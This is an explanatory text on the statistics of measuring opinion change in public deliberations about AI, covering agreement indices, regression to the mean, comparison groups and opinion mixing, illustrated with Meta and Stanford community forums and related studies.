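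*r*<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − variance / 4

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the answers are as spread out as random ones. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum for agreement. In *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, O'Neill (2017) traces that cut-off to what "amounted to no more than a phone call" and argues against using it as a general rule.

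Van der Eijk (2001) proposed a coefficient, A, in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales* that depends on the shape of the distribution of answers. A is 1 if everyone chooses the same answer, 0 if people spread evenly over all the answers, and −1 if half the group is at each end. *What polarizes citizens?* applies it to 817 questions put to an online panel in Germany.

| Ratings | Standard deviation | *r*<sub>wg</sub> | A |
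|---|---|---|---|
| Invented group before: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.87 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Invented group after: 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Two camps: 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6 | 2.19 | −0.20 | −0.27 |
| One dissenter: 1, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 2.16 | −0.17 | 0.34 |

All three measures show that the invented group converged. But the standard deviation and *r*<sub>wg</sub> are almost the same for the group with two camps and the group with one dissenter, since both measures depend only on the variance. The measure A clearly separates the two groups. Some researchers reset negative values of *r*<sub>wg</sub> to 0, which O'Neill criticises because it discards information about disagreement.

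To calculate A, one draws a bar chart of the answers and cuts it into horizontal layers, as Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, demonstrates. For the group with one dissenter, the bottom layer holds one answer each at 1, 6 and 7, and the layer above holds the other three 6s. If the scale has K answers and a layer fills S of them, the layer's score is:

U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

U measures how far the layer has a single peak. One takes every possible set of three answers on the scale and looks for those in which two are filled and one is empty. In a number of sets, T, the empty answer comes first or last, which fits a single peak. In the others, G, it lies in the middle, which suggests a gap between camps. Then:

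U = ((K − 2)T − (K − 1)G) / ((K − 2)(T + G))

In the bottom layer, T is 4 and G is 8, so U is −0.47 and the layer's score is −0.31. The upper layer covers only one answer option and scores 1. Each layer holds half of the six answers, so A is the average of the two scores, 0.34.

A doesn't show which answer is the most common, according to the notes on R-Forge, a site that hosts software for calculating it. If a whole group moved from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", A would be 1 before and after. An analyst would need to report the mean or the full distribution as well. With six people, the full distribution takes up less space than the statistics.

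### When rankings and ratings disagree

People can converge in their ratings without converging in their rankings, or the reverse. Suppose one person rates safety, honesty, privacy and autonomy at 7, 6, 5 and 4, and another rates them at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their rankings are identical, so Kendall's W is 1, but their ratings differ by three points on every value. If the second person raised every rating by three points, the ratings would converge completely and the rankings wouldn't change.

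In the invented group, both the rankings and the ratings converge, but the changes don't come from the same people. Person 1 makes the largest change in rating, from 2 to 4, but keeps the same ranking. Persons 3 and 4 change only their rankings, and Person 4's ranking changes the most in the group. All six people change their rating, their ranking, or both.

The answers to the two questions also seem to contradict each other. Before the discussion, Person 1 ranks safety first but gives the lowest rating to the statement about refusing harmful requests, while Person 6 ranks safety last and gives that statement the highest rating. Across the group, the correlation between safety's position in the ranking and the rating is 0.87, so people who rank safety lower tend to agree more that an AI system should refuse harmful requests.

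There are sensible reasons to answer like this, though the six may have been careless. Person 1 might care most about safety and still think that refusing "any request that could help someone cause harm" would rule out ordinary questions about chemistry or medicine. Person 6 might put honesty and privacy first and see no conflict with refusing, since a chatbot can decline a request without lying or revealing anything. The ranking shows which value a person thinks should take priority when two conflict, while the rating shows whether they accept one particular rule. A developer who inferred the rule from the ranking would expect Person 1 to support it most strongly.

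## What a before-and-after comparison can show

Organisers who compare two questionnaires usually want to know whether the discussion changed people's answers. The questionnaires alone show only that the answers changed. To conclude that the discussion changed them, an organiser has to assume five things:

1. If nothing had happened between the questionnaires, people would have given the same answers again.
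2. Nothing apart from the discussion changed their minds.
3. Both times, they gave their own opinion and not the one they thought the organisers wanted.
4. They understood the question in the same way both times.
5. The results from before and after cover the same people.

### Asking the same people twice

People often answer the same question differently on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this with choices that could be used to train an AI system for allocating transplants. In each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks, participants judged 60 pairs of invented patients, choosing which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Participants did not discuss the pairs with each other, yet between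 6% and 20% of answers, depending on the pair, differed from that person's usual answer. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports 10% to 18% for controversial cases, based on similar questions asked over ten sessions.

Comparing two questionnaires can show even more change than this, because either answer may be the unusual one. Someone who departs from their usual choice at random one time in five will answer the two questionnaires differently 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

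Answers were least stable for the hardest pairs, in which each patient had several advantages over the other. Organisers of deliberations also tend to pick hard questions.

Some participants changed in a consistent way, relying on fewer of the eight facts about each patient as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites psychological evidence that people form preferences about unfamiliar matters while they answer, so their first few choices can be unstable. Many people have never thought about what an AI agent should be allowed to do, so their answers to a first questionnaire may be less settled than their answers to a second, even if they talk to no one in between.

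### Why extreme answers move inward

Inconsistency has a predictable effect on people who start with extreme answers. Suppose a large number of people rate the invented group's statement about refusing harmful requests. The mean is 4.5 both times, the spread is the same both times, and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.7. For people who gave a particular first rating, the average second rating is:

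expected second rating = mean + correlation × (first rating − mean)

For those who first answered 7, this is 4.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 6.25.

| First rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average second rating | 2.75 | 3.45 | 4.15 | 4.85 | 5.55 | 6.25 |

This is regression to the mean. Some people who answer 7 would usually answer 5 or 6 but happened to feel strongly that day, and the second time they tend to return to their usual answer. Trochim's *Regression to the Mean* gives the size of the effect as a percentage, 100 × (1 − correlation). With a correlation of 0.7, a group selected for its extreme answers moves 30% of the way back to the mean.

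An organiser who looked only at the people with strong opinions would see them become more moderate at both ends of the scale, but the overall spread has not changed. While some people move from 7 to 6, others move from 6 to 7 and take their place. The formula gives only averages, and individual second ratings scatter around them. The invented group's initial variance was 3.5. Differences between the averages account for 0.7² = 49% of the variance in the second ratings, or 1.715, and the scatter accounts for the other 1.785, so the total is still 3.5.

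Bland (2017) shows the same thing in *Errors of Measurement* with the pulses of 185 students, each measured by two classmates during one practical class. The mean was about 73 beats per minute. Students whose first reading was around 60 averaged 66 on the second, yet the standard deviations of the two sets of readings were nearly the same, at 10.4 and 9.8.

Regression to the mean also appears when the readings are compared in reverse order. Students whose second reading was around 60 had averaged 65 on the first, and nothing that happened between the readings could have caused this. The same comparison provides a simple check for a deliberation. If regression alone explains the change, people with extreme answers at the end will have been less extreme at the start. In the invented group, Person 6 finishes furthest from the mean, at 6, but started even further away, at 7. Regression alone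 would not usually produce that pattern, though six people are too few for the check to show much.

Regression to the mean can reduce the spread of answers if someone selects groups because their members disagree. This is why the artificial groups that Navajas and colleagues assembled from students' ratings converged without any conversation. A similar problem arises when an organiser selects the most divisive questions from a survey and uses the same survey as the "before" measurement. Bland recommends measuring twice before the intervention, with one measurement used to select and the other as the baseline. vTaiwan in effect did this, because it didn't reuse its online vote as the baseline.

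Regression to the mean can occur even when people's opinions have really changed. Healy and Goldstein (1978) explain in *Regression to the mean* that it results from anything that lowers the correlation between the before and after scores below 1, including real changes that differ from person to person. Trochim stresses that it describes groups, not individuals, so Person 6's move from 7 to 6 could be chance, persuasion or both.

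### A smaller spread without persuasion

Regression to the mean doesn't by itself change the overall spread of ratings, but the spread can fall if people answer less erratically the second time. The variance of the ratings is the variance of people's lasting opinions plus the variance of the random error. In the example, if lasting opinions don't change and the error is equally large both times, the correlation of 0.7 means that lasting opinions make up 70% of the variance of 3.5, or 2.45, and error makes up the remaining 1.05.

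Suppose people read the question more carefully the second time, which halves the error variance. The total variance falls to 2.45 + 0.525 = 2.975, and the standard deviation falls by 8%, from 1.87 to 1.72. An organiser would see a modest convergence, although nobody had moved towards anyone else. The falls on four of vTaiwan's five statements were about this size, so a drop in error variance could account for much of them.

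A drop in error can explain only part of the fall in the invented group's standard deviation. If all the error disappeared, the standard deviation would still be 1.57, but it fell to 0.82. For a drop in error alone to produce that result, error would have had to make up about 81% of the variance in the first ratings. The two sets of ratings would then usually have a correlation of about 0.44, not the 0.92 in the data.

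An organiser could ask some people the same question twice in the weeks before the event to learn how consistently they answer it. The organiser could then judge whether a fall in the spread of answers is too large to be explained by a fall in error alone.

### Briefings, first questionnaires and outside events

Participants learn from the information they are given as well as from each other. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) analysed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They suggest that private reflection, which they call "deliberation within", may matter more than theorists of deliberation assume. Someone who compared only the first and last questionnaires might have attributed to the discussion changes that had mostly happened before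 it began.

The first questionnaire can also influence people. They learn from it what the organisers consider important, and they can start thinking about the issues before the event. The experts in the autonomous weapons study ranked the options three days before their session, so they had time to reconsider on their own.

News and campaigns can also change opinions if the two questionnaires are far apart in time. In 2000, participants in a Danish Deliberative Poll discussed whether the country should adopt the euro, during a national referendum campaign. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, as the share without a stated opinion fell from 18% to 1%. The general public also learned from the campaign, though less than the participants did, so some of what the participants learned may have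 come from the campaign rather than the event.

A short interval leaves less time for outside events, but people are then more likely to remember their first answer and repeat it. Bland advises leaving enough time for them to forget.

### Pleasing the organisers

People who enjoyed an event, or were paid to attend, may want to give the organisers a good result, and they can often guess what that is. If a moderator has spent two hours helping a group find common ground, a participant may choose a more moderate rating out of politeness. Private questionnaires reduce pressure from other members but not the wish to please whoever reads the answers.

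Some researchers hide the purpose of a study, but the organiser of a public assembly can hardly conceal that it is about finding agreement. The organiser can at least have someone else run the questionnaire, and can include some questions on which the group would not expect to agree.

### A different understanding of the question

Person 1 in the invented group raised their rating of the statement about refusing harmful requests from 2 to 4. They could have done so without changing their mind about what a chatbot should do, if the others had convinced them that the statement covered only serious threats and not ordinary questions about chemistry. One of the weapons experts similarly said that the discussion had changed how she read the options.

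Unlike in the other problems, the discussion did cause the change, so comparing the group with people who had no discussion wouldn't reveal the mistake. An organiser could instead ask about specific cases before and after the discussion, such as whether a chatbot should explain which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If Person 1 agrees more with the general statement afterwards but judges all the cases the same way, their reading of the statement has probably changed more than their values.

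### People who leave

Dropout can change a result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 participants support a policy at the start, and ten opponents then leave. At the end, 60 of the remaining 90 support it, so support appears to have risen from 60% to 67%.

Counting only the people who answered both times, as vTaiwan apparently did, removes this illusion, but the people who stay may still differ from those who leave. In the kidney study, 404 of the 1,410 participants passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. These 404 may have been more careful than the others, in which case the true rate of inconsistency is higher than 6% to 20%.

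### Three collective dialogues without a comparison group

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) had members of the US public help write guidelines for AI assistants on three topics: medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. The work was part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input. Each topic involved 1,500 or 1,600 participants over about two weeks.

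The participants took part in online dialogues and never met. In each dialogue, they read some background, typed answers to open questions, and voted on other people's answers. The team used views from a first dialogue of 250 to 300 people to draft a policy with the help of GPT-4, a language model. Experts revised the draft, and the team then collected feedback on it in a second dialogue of the same size. In a third, 1,000 people voted on the final version.

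Konya and colleagues looked for changes of opinion by asking participants the same question twice. Before and after the first and second dialogues, they asked whether the public has useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose every time. In the third dialogue, they asked participants whether they supported the policy, had them evaluate each clause, and asked again. Support also rose every time. They call these results "basic evidence of deliberative state change" caused by taking part.

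Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the results all went in the same direction. Regression to the mean is also unlikely, because the percentages cover participants in general, not only those who had said no at first. Outside events had little time to affect the answers, since both questions were part of the same dialogue.

The remaining explanations are harder to rule out, because a bias in the design would recur each time the exercise was repeated. Participants had just been supplying the public's insights to people developing AI policy. They may have called those insights useful because they had read some good ones, because they wanted their own effort to count, or because they knew what the organisers hoped to hear. About 10% of the people recruited for each dialogue did not finish it, so dropout could also explain a small rise if the before and after percentages covered different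 people.

Participants voted on each clause between the two questions about overall support, so the rise in support for the policies is not evidence about the effect of discussion. Voting may have made people read the policy more closely. But most clauses were popular, with support from 63% to 95%, and someone who has just approved a dozen of them may find it awkward to reject the whole policy. The outline for the third dialogue puts the question about overall support after the clauses, so the headline result, support of 75% to 81%, is probably the higher of the two measurements.

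Konya and colleagues describe their check as simple, and it was a small part of a project with other aims. They could have strengthened it with little extra effort by randomly assigning half of their 1,000 online participants to give their overall verdict before seeing the clauses and the other half to give it only afterwards.

### Separating discussion from everything else

A comparison group answers the same questions at the same times but doesn't take part in the discussion. If its answers change too, something other than the discussion caused that change. The explanations a comparison group can rule out depend on what its members do in the meantime. Some large public forums on AI have included one.

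| Group | Answers the questionnaires | Reads the briefing | Reflects alone, with guidance | Discusses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Information only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Individual deliberation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group deliberation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the last two rows comes closest to measuring the effect of the discussion itself. Comparing the discussion group with people who only answered questionnaires gives the combined effect of the briefing, the reflection and the discussion. That may be all a government needs to know to decide whether to hold an assembly, but it doesn't show that the discussion was necessary for the effect.

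The results of a comparison depend on who joins each group as well as what the groups do. People who volunteer for a discussion may be more open to persuasion than people who stay at home. *Does talking matter?*, a study of a citizens' assembly in Ireland, included a group that received the assembly's information but did not deliberate. It was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. With random assignment, any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

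Even chance differences between the groups' first ratings can mislead an analyst who compares average changes. Suppose the discussion group starts with a mean of 4.8 and the comparison group with 4.2, and the discussion has no effect. If the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.7, regression toward the mean brings the groups to 4.71 and 4.29. The discussion group has fallen by 0.09 and the comparison group has risen by the same amount, so the discussion appears to have lowered agreement by 0.18. Bland recommends *analysis of covariance*, which avoids this problem by comparing the groups' second ratings after adjusting for the first ones.

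If random assignment is impossible, a third questionnaire between the briefing and the discussion, as in the study of AI-guided reflection, at least separates the changes measured at each stage. Those changes still include some ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. The discussion could also appear weak because it came second, since people who have just changed their minds because of a briefing may have little reason to change them again.

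### An experiment with two senators' constituents

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) used random assignment to compare discussion with private reflection. In 2017, the researchers recruited constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, to consider immigration reform. The senators did not join in, but participants knew the senators would receive a report.

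The analysis covers 402 people in three conditions:

- *Public deliberation* (198 people): Participants joined one of 39 moderated online groups of two to nine people. They watched videos about three approaches to reform and discussed the advantages and drawbacks by text chat for 45 minutes to an hour.
- *Individual deliberation* (102 people): Participants went through the same material and the same trade-offs in a questionnaire, alone. It made them wait before moving to the next screen, so they couldn't rush.
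- *Information only* (102 people): Participants had access to the same material but could skip it.

Afterwards, everyone answered 41 questions about nine kinds of benefit, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100%. Compared with receiving information only, individual deliberation raised the scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 5.2) and public deliberation by 5.8 points (4.3 to 7.4). The difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.006), though individual deliberation still produced more than half of the benefit of public deliberation.

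Discussion's clearest advantage was in how people felt about the experience. It raised their opinion of the session by 10 points, compared with 4 for individual deliberation, and their enthusiasm about the issue by 9, compared with 3. People who discussed the issue were also more likely to say they had learned something or changed their minds. Individual deliberation did slightly better on a quiz about immigration (7 points against 4), though chance could explain that difference.

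The experiment doesn't show whether discussion changed people's policy views or brought them closer together. Participants in the discussions ranked six policies and later recorded which they favoured, but the nine outcomes don't include those preferences. The outcomes do include whether people thought they had changed their minds, which is weaker evidence.

Uneven dropout weakened the random assignment. People in the discussion condition had to turn up at a set time, whereas the others could fill in a 10-to-20-minute questionnaire whenever they liked. Another 32 people took part in a discussion but did not complete the final survey. Minozzi and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented kinds of people, based on characteristics such as age, education and political interest. Weighting can't correct for characteristics they did not measure.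 For example, people who like arguing about politics may have been more likely to attend, and they would probably have rated the session higher. The discussions also took longer than the questionnaire, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time spent on the subject.

### Whether a change lasts

The questionnaire at the end of a session records what people think while the arguments are still fresh. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes an experiment that measured participants' values again after they had moved on to something else. The experiment used conversations with a language model rather than group discussions, but its design would also suit a deliberation.

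The researchers gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas, one after another, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. For each, participants wrote advice and then completed a values questionnaire. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had generated.

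The main score was the weight people gave to personal values, such as success and independence, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as security and caring for others. Right after the conversations, this score had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the comparison group, depending on the model. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the comparison group was between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

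Both the third measurement and the comparison group affected the conclusion. Without the third measurement, a short chat would have appeared to make people more self-interested, and the study would not have shown that the effect was brief. The comparison group's score also rose gradually over the session. Without that group, a researcher who compared the first questionnaire with the last would have found a small lasting rise and attributed it to the AI.

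Rahman and colleagues also addressed two of the other rival explanations. They told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and mentioned changing values only at the end. To prevent people from repeating remembered answers, they divided a 57-item questionnaire into three sets of 19 and used a different set each time. In a preliminary study, the average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.79. By Trochim's formula, people with extreme scores on one set would therefore score about 21% closer to the mean on another, even if their values stayed the same.

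The experiment doesn't show how quickly such shifts fade in general. The whole session took about half an hour, and the last questionnaire followed a new dilemma, so the change of subject, rather than the passing of time, may have ended the effect. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the text. Other effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to persuade people changed their moral judgments for two weeks. Three months after the Deliberative Poll in Denmark, a follow-up found that participants had kept what they learned.

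More frequent questionnaires would also reveal changes that a single comparison misses. At least 20% of the Danish participants changed their minds more than once, so some could have ended where they began and shown no change. But each additional questionnaire gives people another reason to think about the subject, and a later one leaves more time for people to drop out and for outside events to affect their answers. The comparison group therefore has to answer the follow-up too.

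## Large deliberations on AI with comparison groups

Some of the largest deliberations on AI have included a comparison group. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran all five events in this table, three of them as part of Meta's Community Forums.

| Event | Date | Participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | 1,108 |
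| AI agents | October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | About 1,000 |
| AI policy | October 2025 | 202 across the United States, 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 |
| AI agents, industry-wide | November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | None mentioned in the summaries |
| AI glasses and other wearables | November 2025 | 319 in the United States | Size not given |

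### Deliberative Polling online

Stanford's online version of Deliberative Polling alternates small-group discussions with expert sessions. Participants talk by video, usually in groups of 5 to 12, and software moderates. According to *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), each person can speak for up to 45 seconds before the next person in the queue gets a turn, and the group can vote to move on to another proposal. At the end, group members draft and rank questions for the experts.

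The generative-AI forum is an example of how the organisers form a comparison group. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 members of its online panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. YouGov assigned 3,974 of them to be invited and the other 1,502 to the comparison group. Goyal and colleagues say the assignment was random. Everyone in both groups had wanted to attend, so the comparison isn't between people who like discussing policy and people who don't.

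Uneven attendance weakened this design, as it did the experiment with two senators' constituents. 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the comparison group completed the second questionnaire. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and consider them generalisable to each country's population. However, the weights don't adjust for people's willingness to take part in a weekend of discussion about chatbots.

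The comparison group received no briefing and heard no experts, so the results cover the effect of the whole event.

### The generative-AI forum

Participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, such as whether chatbots should use past conversations, give answers that some people might find offensive, or have romantic relationships with users. They rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped run the forum, describes Meta as the forum's sponsor. Meta also chose the four countries.

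Chang and colleagues estimated the event's effect by subtracting the comparison group's average change from the participants' average change, a calculation called *difference-in-differences*. The largest estimated effect was in Brazil, on a proposal that chatbots should use past conversations to improve the user's experience even if the user is not informed.

| Country | Participants' change | Comparison group's change | Difference |
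|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Without the comparison group, German opinion would appear to have shifted almost as much as Brazilian opinion. In the United States, the fall among people who had only answered the questionnaires was more than a third as large as the fall among those who deliberated.

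Spain's largest difference, +0.99, was on letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can delete their history. Some differences were zero. In the United States, for example, support for the same proposal without the right to delete rose by 0.09 points in both groups.

The report compares ratings of 36 proposals in four countries, which gives 144 results. Participants' ratings changed significantly in 53 cases, but the change differed significantly from the comparison group's in only 30 of the 144. In the United States, the corresponding counts were 16 and 4. Subtracting the comparison group's change adds that group's random variation, so the comparison may have missed some real effects. But 144 tests would produce about seven significant results by chance even if the event had no effect, so a few of the 30 are probably false alarms.

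The direction of the event's effect varied by country. On letting people use chatbots in their relationships without telling the other person, the difference was −0.73 in Brazil and +0.45 in Germany. The German difference was positive because participants' support fell slightly while the comparison group's fell by more.

### When the groups start apart

Germany's largest difference, +1.01, was on whether chatbots should get their information mainly from organisations in the user's country. Participants' average rating rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the comparison group's fell from 6.02 to 5.49. Just over half of the difference came from the fall among people who hadn't attended.

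The two German groups' opinions differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Five of Germany's eight significant differences-in-differences were on those 13 proposals, and in all five the original gap narrowed or reversed.

Regression to the mean could explain part of this. If the original gaps were due to chance, and the correlation between people's first and second ratings was 0.5, the gaps would on average have halved even without the event. In three of the five cases, the gap shrank to between 33% and 42% of its original size, which is not much less than half. However, 13 gaps are more than chance would usually produce, and regression wouldn't remove a lasting difference between the kinds of people in the two groups. Analysis of covariance would adjust for the gaps, but not for who chose to attend.

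### AI agents in five countries

The October 2024 forum was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants considered 19 proposals on questions such as how agents should remember people's preferences and whether agents should ask questions before acting. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents remembering earlier conversations, as long as users know about it and can control it.

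Opinions of AI also improved. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 11.8 percentage points in Turkey, from 76.0% to 87.8%, but by only 1.1 points in South Africa. These were the largest and smallest rises in a table published by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). The table doesn't include the comparison group, so it can't show how much of either rise was due to the event.

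*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, also reports that the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. It describes the comparison group of about 1,000 people but gives no figures for how their answers changed. The summary calls the forum a partnership between Meta and the lab, without saying who paid for it.

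### The National Deliberation on AI Policies

The October 2025 event was more directly linked to legislation. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people but does not regulate chatbots. The topics included AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use it. The lab's description names no sponsor and gives no figures for changes in opinion.

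The Colorado samples could detect only a very large effect. The generative-AI results imply that individual changes have a standard deviation of roughly 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If so, the average changes of the 52 participants and the 67 people in the comparison group would have to differ by about 1.1 points to be statistically significant. Only one of the 144 differences in the generative-AI forum was that large. The national samples could detect a difference of about 0.55 points.

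### The newest forums

Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in the Industry-Wide Forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for complex medical or financial tasks. They became more open to giving agents autonomy if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than inferring it from their location or language.

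Neither Meta's summary nor the announcement from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports how far opinions moved or how the companies shared the costs. The findings describe what people thought after being briefed and discussing the issues, which may be what the companies most need to know, but they don't show that people thought something different beforehand.

Stanford's results from the forum on wearables, published in June 2026, include figures for each proposal. Meta, which sells AI glasses, organised the event with the lab. The largest change was in support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules for AI glasses, which rose from 6.53 to 7.83 on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants' average agreement that the glasses would help them do what they need to do at work changed by only 0.01 points.

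The introduction says the comparison group can isolate the event's effect, but the results compare the two groups only before the event. Three-quarters of the significant changes in the 2023 American results disappeared after the subtraction, which is a reason for caution about the smaller shifts. The rise of 1.30 points is more convincing, because no average rating in the 2023 comparison groups changed by more than 0.58 points.

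Support and opposition could both rise because fewer people had no opinion at the end, as in the Danish poll on the euro. For glasses that decide what to record but ask permission first, support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% and opposition from 29.4% to 32.9%, while the average rating barely changed.

### Measuring opinion mixing

Stanford's reports mainly show whether average opinion moved. Goyal and colleagues used data from two Meta forums to study how individuals' opinions moved relative to one another. They call this opinion mixing, and it can happen whether or not the overall spread of opinion changes.

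One of the two, the generative-AI forum, had 1,529 participants and a comparison group of 1,094, counting only people who submitted both questionnaires. The questionnaires included 44 opinion questions. The other, held in 2022, was about the Metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual worlds. It had 6,342 participants from 32 countries, a comparison group of 6,101, and 71 opinion questions, many about bullying and harassment.

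To measure mixing, Goyal and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau for each question. Here, tau compares how the same people are ordered, from lowest rating to highest, before and after the event, whereas in the earlier calculations it compared how two people ranked the same options. Each pair of people scores +1 if the person with the higher rating before the event also has the higher rating afterwards, and −1 if the order has reversed. Tau is the average score across all pairs.

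Many people give the same whole-number rating, so the method needs a way to break ties. Goyal and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 0.1 to each person's ratings, using the same number both times. Two people who tie both times therefore count as having kept their order.

The six people in the invented group gave ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 before the discussion and 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 after it. Of the 15 pairs they form, 11 keep their order and 4 become tied. Ties are broken at random, so each tied pair has an even chance of counting as a reversal. Tau is therefore 0.73 on average but can range from 0.47 to 1. Tie-breaking matters much less with thousands of people.

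Now suppose the six had ended with the same ratings in reverse order, so that Person 1 moved from 2 to 6 and Person 6 from 7 to 4. The mean and standard deviation would be the same as in the original example, where people moved closer together without overtaking one another. But tau would average −0.73, because those who had agreed least with refusing harmful requests would now agree most.

Goyal and colleagues state that tau stays at 1 if the spread shrinks and people stay in the same order. That is true on a continuous scale, but on a whole-number scale convergence can create ties and so lower tau, as it does in the invented group. Tau therefore doesn't completely separate mixing from convergence.

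### How much people changed places

Tau was lower among participants than in the comparison group on 69 of the 71 Metaverse questions (97%) and 41 of the 44 generative-AI questions (93%).

| | Metaverse: participants | Metaverse: comparison | Generative AI: participants | Generative AI: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Share of pairs that kept their order | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
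| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

The second row converts tau into a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2. The effect on mixing was very consistent but small. About a third of pairs changed order in the comparison groups, and the events added two or three reversals per hundred pairs.

Ties created by convergence are unlikely to explain the Metaverse result, because participants there converged less than the comparison group. Such ties may have contributed a little in the generative-AI forum, where participants converged more.

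Goyal and colleagues interpret mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their opinions. But random answers also change people's order, so participants who were tired after a long event could produce the same result. The researchers also combine all the countries in each forum. If Brazilians become less favourable to a proposal and Germans more favourable, people from the two countries can change places even if the order within each country stays the same. Calculating tau separately for each country would show how much this affects the result.

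The statistical tests treat the questions as independent evidence, although the same people answered all of them. A chance difference between the two groups in how carefully people answered could therefore affect dozens of questions at once. A second forum, with different participants and a different subject, produced a similar result, which makes that explanation less likely.

Goyal and colleagues also measured *stance softening*, the negative of the correlation between people's first rating and the change in their rating. It was slightly higher among participants than in the comparison group, at 0.591 versus 0.582 in the Metaverse forum and 0.564 versus 0.526 in the generative-AI forum.

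This adds less evidence than it seems to. If the spread of ratings stays the same and the correlation between first and second ratings is r, the softening score is:

√((1 − r) / 2)

Anything that lowers the correlation therefore raises the score. Random answers would score 0.71, more than the participants in either forum. Much of the small difference in softening may just be another effect of the mixing that tau already measured.

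### Convergence without discussion

Ratings in the comparison groups converged, although the participants had no contact with one another. The variance of the ratings fell on 69 of the 71 Metaverse questions and 43 of the 44 generative-AI questions. The median fall was 6.8% for the Metaverse questions and 5.8% for the generative-AI questions, which corresponds to a fall of about 3% in the standard deviation.

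Goyal and colleagues attribute this to *panel conditioning*, in which answering a survey changes how people answer it again. Some people may have thought more about the issues after the first questionnaire, and some may have answered less erratically the second time.

A small reduction in random error would be enough to lower the variance by 6.8%. In the Metaverse comparison group, the softening score implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between first and second ratings. If people's lasting opinions didn't change, random error would have made up about 60% of the variance in the first ratings, so that error would only need to fall by about a ninth. The data can't show whether random error fell or people changed their minds.

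In the Metaverse forum, the variance of participants' ratings fell on 61% of questions and rose on 39%. In the generative-AI forum, it usually fell, and it fell by more than 10% on 20 of the 44 questions, compared with 6 in the comparison group. Goyal and colleagues suggest that discussion can bring people's views closer on some issues and make their differences clearer on others, depending on the arguments they hear and their initial views.

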